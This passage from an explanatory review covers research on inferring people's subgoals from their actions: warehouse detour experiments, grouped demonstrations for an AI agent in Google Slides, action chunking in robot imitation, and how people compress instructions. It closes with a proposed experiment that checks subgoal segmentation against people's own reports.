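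People can also infer a goal from a detour. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, showed 29 adults the paths of workers through a warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job had one or more lists of items to deliver, and workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths, then judged how many lists the job had and which items were on each.

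In the researchers' model, workers usually take the shortest route through the items on their list. A pointless detour of two steps is so improbable that encoding it would take about 35 bits. Specifying one of the 63 possible lists takes only 6 bits, so adding a list that explains the detour shortens the encoding. The model also makes reusing a list for several paths much more probable than adding a new one. After seven paths, the eighth has only a 0.2% chance of needing a new list.

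| Model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Efficient routes and shared lists | 0.973 |
| Efficient routes, each path considered separately | 0.644 |
| Every item the worker collected was on the list | 0.495 |
| How often the items appeared on the paths | 0.267 |

In one job, all the paths included item 5, and some detoured to reach it. People and the full model inferred that the list contained only item 5, while the other models added unnecessary lists. A program that looked only for repeated runs of moves could have missed this shared item, because workers reached it from different starting points.

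The model predicted observers' judgments very well, with a correlation of 0.973. Because the researchers had chosen the correct lists, the experiment did not test how well the model or the observers would recover a real worker's intentions. In a second experiment, a simulated helper used the model to decide which item to fetch for a simulated worker. The pair did almost as well as when the helper knew the lists.

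### Whether agents plan better from grouped records

Knowing where a demonstration's parts begin and end may help an AI agent follow it. Xing, Lin and Lieberman tested this in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (June 2026), using the language model Claude Sonnet 4 in Google Slides. They reported results for 43 vague tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 precise ones. The model received either no demonstration, a flat list of recorded actions, or the same actions grouped under labels such as "Open text box tool". It tried each task three times and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

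| Demonstration | Vague tasks passed | Successful attempts at vague tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 43 (76.7%) | 102 of 129 |
| Flat list | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | 110 of 129 |
| Groups with labels and extra notes | 39 of 43 (90.7%) | 113 of 129 |
| Groups with labels only | 39 of 43 (90.7%) | 115 of 129 |

Grouped demonstrations were reliably better than none, but the evidence that they beat flat lists is weak. The difference is two tasks, which the model passed without a demonstration and failed with a flat list. Xing and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The labels also add information that the flat list lacks, so they may have helped more than the grouping. On precise tasks, demonstrations made no reliable difference.

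Fixed rules created the groups, for example by starting a new one when the user moved to another part of the screen. Nobody asked the users about their subgoals, and the rules were not based on finding a short description.

### Why predicting runs of actions helps robots

Many robots learn by imitating people, and most current systems predict a run of future actions from one camera image. Roboticists call this *action chunking*, but these chunks have a fixed length and can start anywhere in a movement. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether robots need to carry out the actions as a run.

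They compared it with two alternatives. In one, the robot chose a single action at each step, based on an image from a fixed number of steps earlier. In the other, the delay varied at random from step to step.

| Robot's method | Success on 90 Libero tasks | Success on hanging a tool |
|---|---|---|
| One action, current image | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Run of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action, fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
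| One action, random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

Random delays did better than runs, or nearly as well, in these simulations and in three tasks with a real robot arm. Lazzati and colleagues say older images help because they come from before the robot's latest errors and make it easier to reproduce people's pauses. Using several delays also has some of the benefits of combining different predictors.

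How the demonstrators themselves organized the task plays a smaller part. When people guided a robot to open a drawer, they paused between reaching the handle and pulling it. A robot that sees only the current image can't tell how long the person has waited, but an earlier image can help it predict when the pause will end. The pause may mark the start of a new part of the task, or the person may have been checking the grip. But across the 90 tasks, there was little correlation between how much earlier images improved predictions of people's actions and how much runs improved the robot's success.

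Treating runs of five actions as units did help when the robot chose 50 to 60 actions a second, perhaps because people adjust their movements only 2 to 10 times a second. Such a unit lasts about a tenth of a second, much shorter than a typical subgoal.

### What people leave out of instructions

People also simplify tasks when they explain them. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports on 50 people who watched demonstrations of 15 tasks and wrote instructions for another person. The 750 instructions grew from 9.1 words for tasks with one event, such as moving a cup, to 15.8 words for tasks with three or more, but the number of separately described steps per event fell from 1.00 to 0.21. For example, an instruction to put all the yellow objects in a bin describes one step even if there are five objects.

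Compression here means using fewer words for a listener who can see the scene. People shorten their descriptions partly by stating a rule, but they also leave out information for the listener to supply. A description length would have to include that information.

Xu and Wu then tested robot-control models on 120 simulated tasks. The best one, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction named every action, object and destination. Changing one feature of the instruction reduced its success as follows:

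| Change to the instruction | Success lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Describes things by features such as their position | 2.8 |
| States the desired result instead of the action | 4.5 |
| Groups several objects under one verb | 7.6 |
| Refers to a whole set of objects at once | 10.4 |
| Leaves out objects or destinations | 11.1 |
| States only the purpose | 15.2 |

The model usually identified the object a description referred to, but was worse at dividing a general instruction into steps or inferring the goal from a purpose. Even with complete instructions, all three models in the study did better when given one step at a time.

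Xu and Wu also note that the instructions in robot training datasets, including the one Shaik and Venkataraman used, are highly repetitive. The reusable programs in them may therefore reflect how the datasets' creators wrote the instructions rather than how people organize tasks.

### A direct test

None of these studies uses description length to infer a person's subgoals and then checks them against that person's own account. Correa and colleagues came closest in their graph experiment, where they compared people's reported subgoals with the predictions of several theories, including the shortest-code theory. But they derived those predictions from the graph and its tasks, not from each person's recorded behavior.

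A direct test could use a simulated building in which people run errands for several days, long enough to form routines:

1. The researchers choose a code and a segmentation method before collecting the data.
2. After some randomly chosen trips, participants watch a replay and mark each place they were trying to reach. Another group answers questions only at the end, to show whether being questioned changes how people behave.
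3. On other trips, the researchers close a usual route partway through, to see whether participants still head for the places they have named.
4. The program divides the recordings without access to the participants' answers or the trips with closed routes.

The replay should ask about particular moments, because people who describe a whole trip may leave out subgoals, as they did steps in Xu and Wu's study. The errands should also include cases in which a short description and an intention are likely to differ:

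| Part of the trip | Does storing it shorten the record? | Is it likely to be a subgoal? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting mail every day by the same route | yes | yes |
| Pausing at the same window every day out of habit | yes | no |
| Returning a borrowed book once | no | yes |
| Collecting mail every day from different starting points | depends on the method | yes |

A program that stores exact sequences of steps may miss the last case, but LOVE might find it because its subroutines can depend on the person's location.

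The researchers would then calculate precision, recall and F1 for each participant. Suppose someone reports four subgoals, and the program finds five, three of which match. Precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.67. To find out how much of this match is specific to that person, the researchers would compare the same five subgoals with the reports of other people who ran the same errands. If the average F1 were still 0.65, the program's subgoals would mostly reflect the building and the errands.

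Researchers should also compare the program with simpler methods, such as choosing the places each person visits most or those with the highest betweenness centrality. A model like that of Nakahashi and colleagues would be a stronger comparison, because it can infer a subgoal from a single detour. If it matched people's reports better than a program based only on repeated actions, the efficiency of a person's route would be a better guide to their intentions than repetition.
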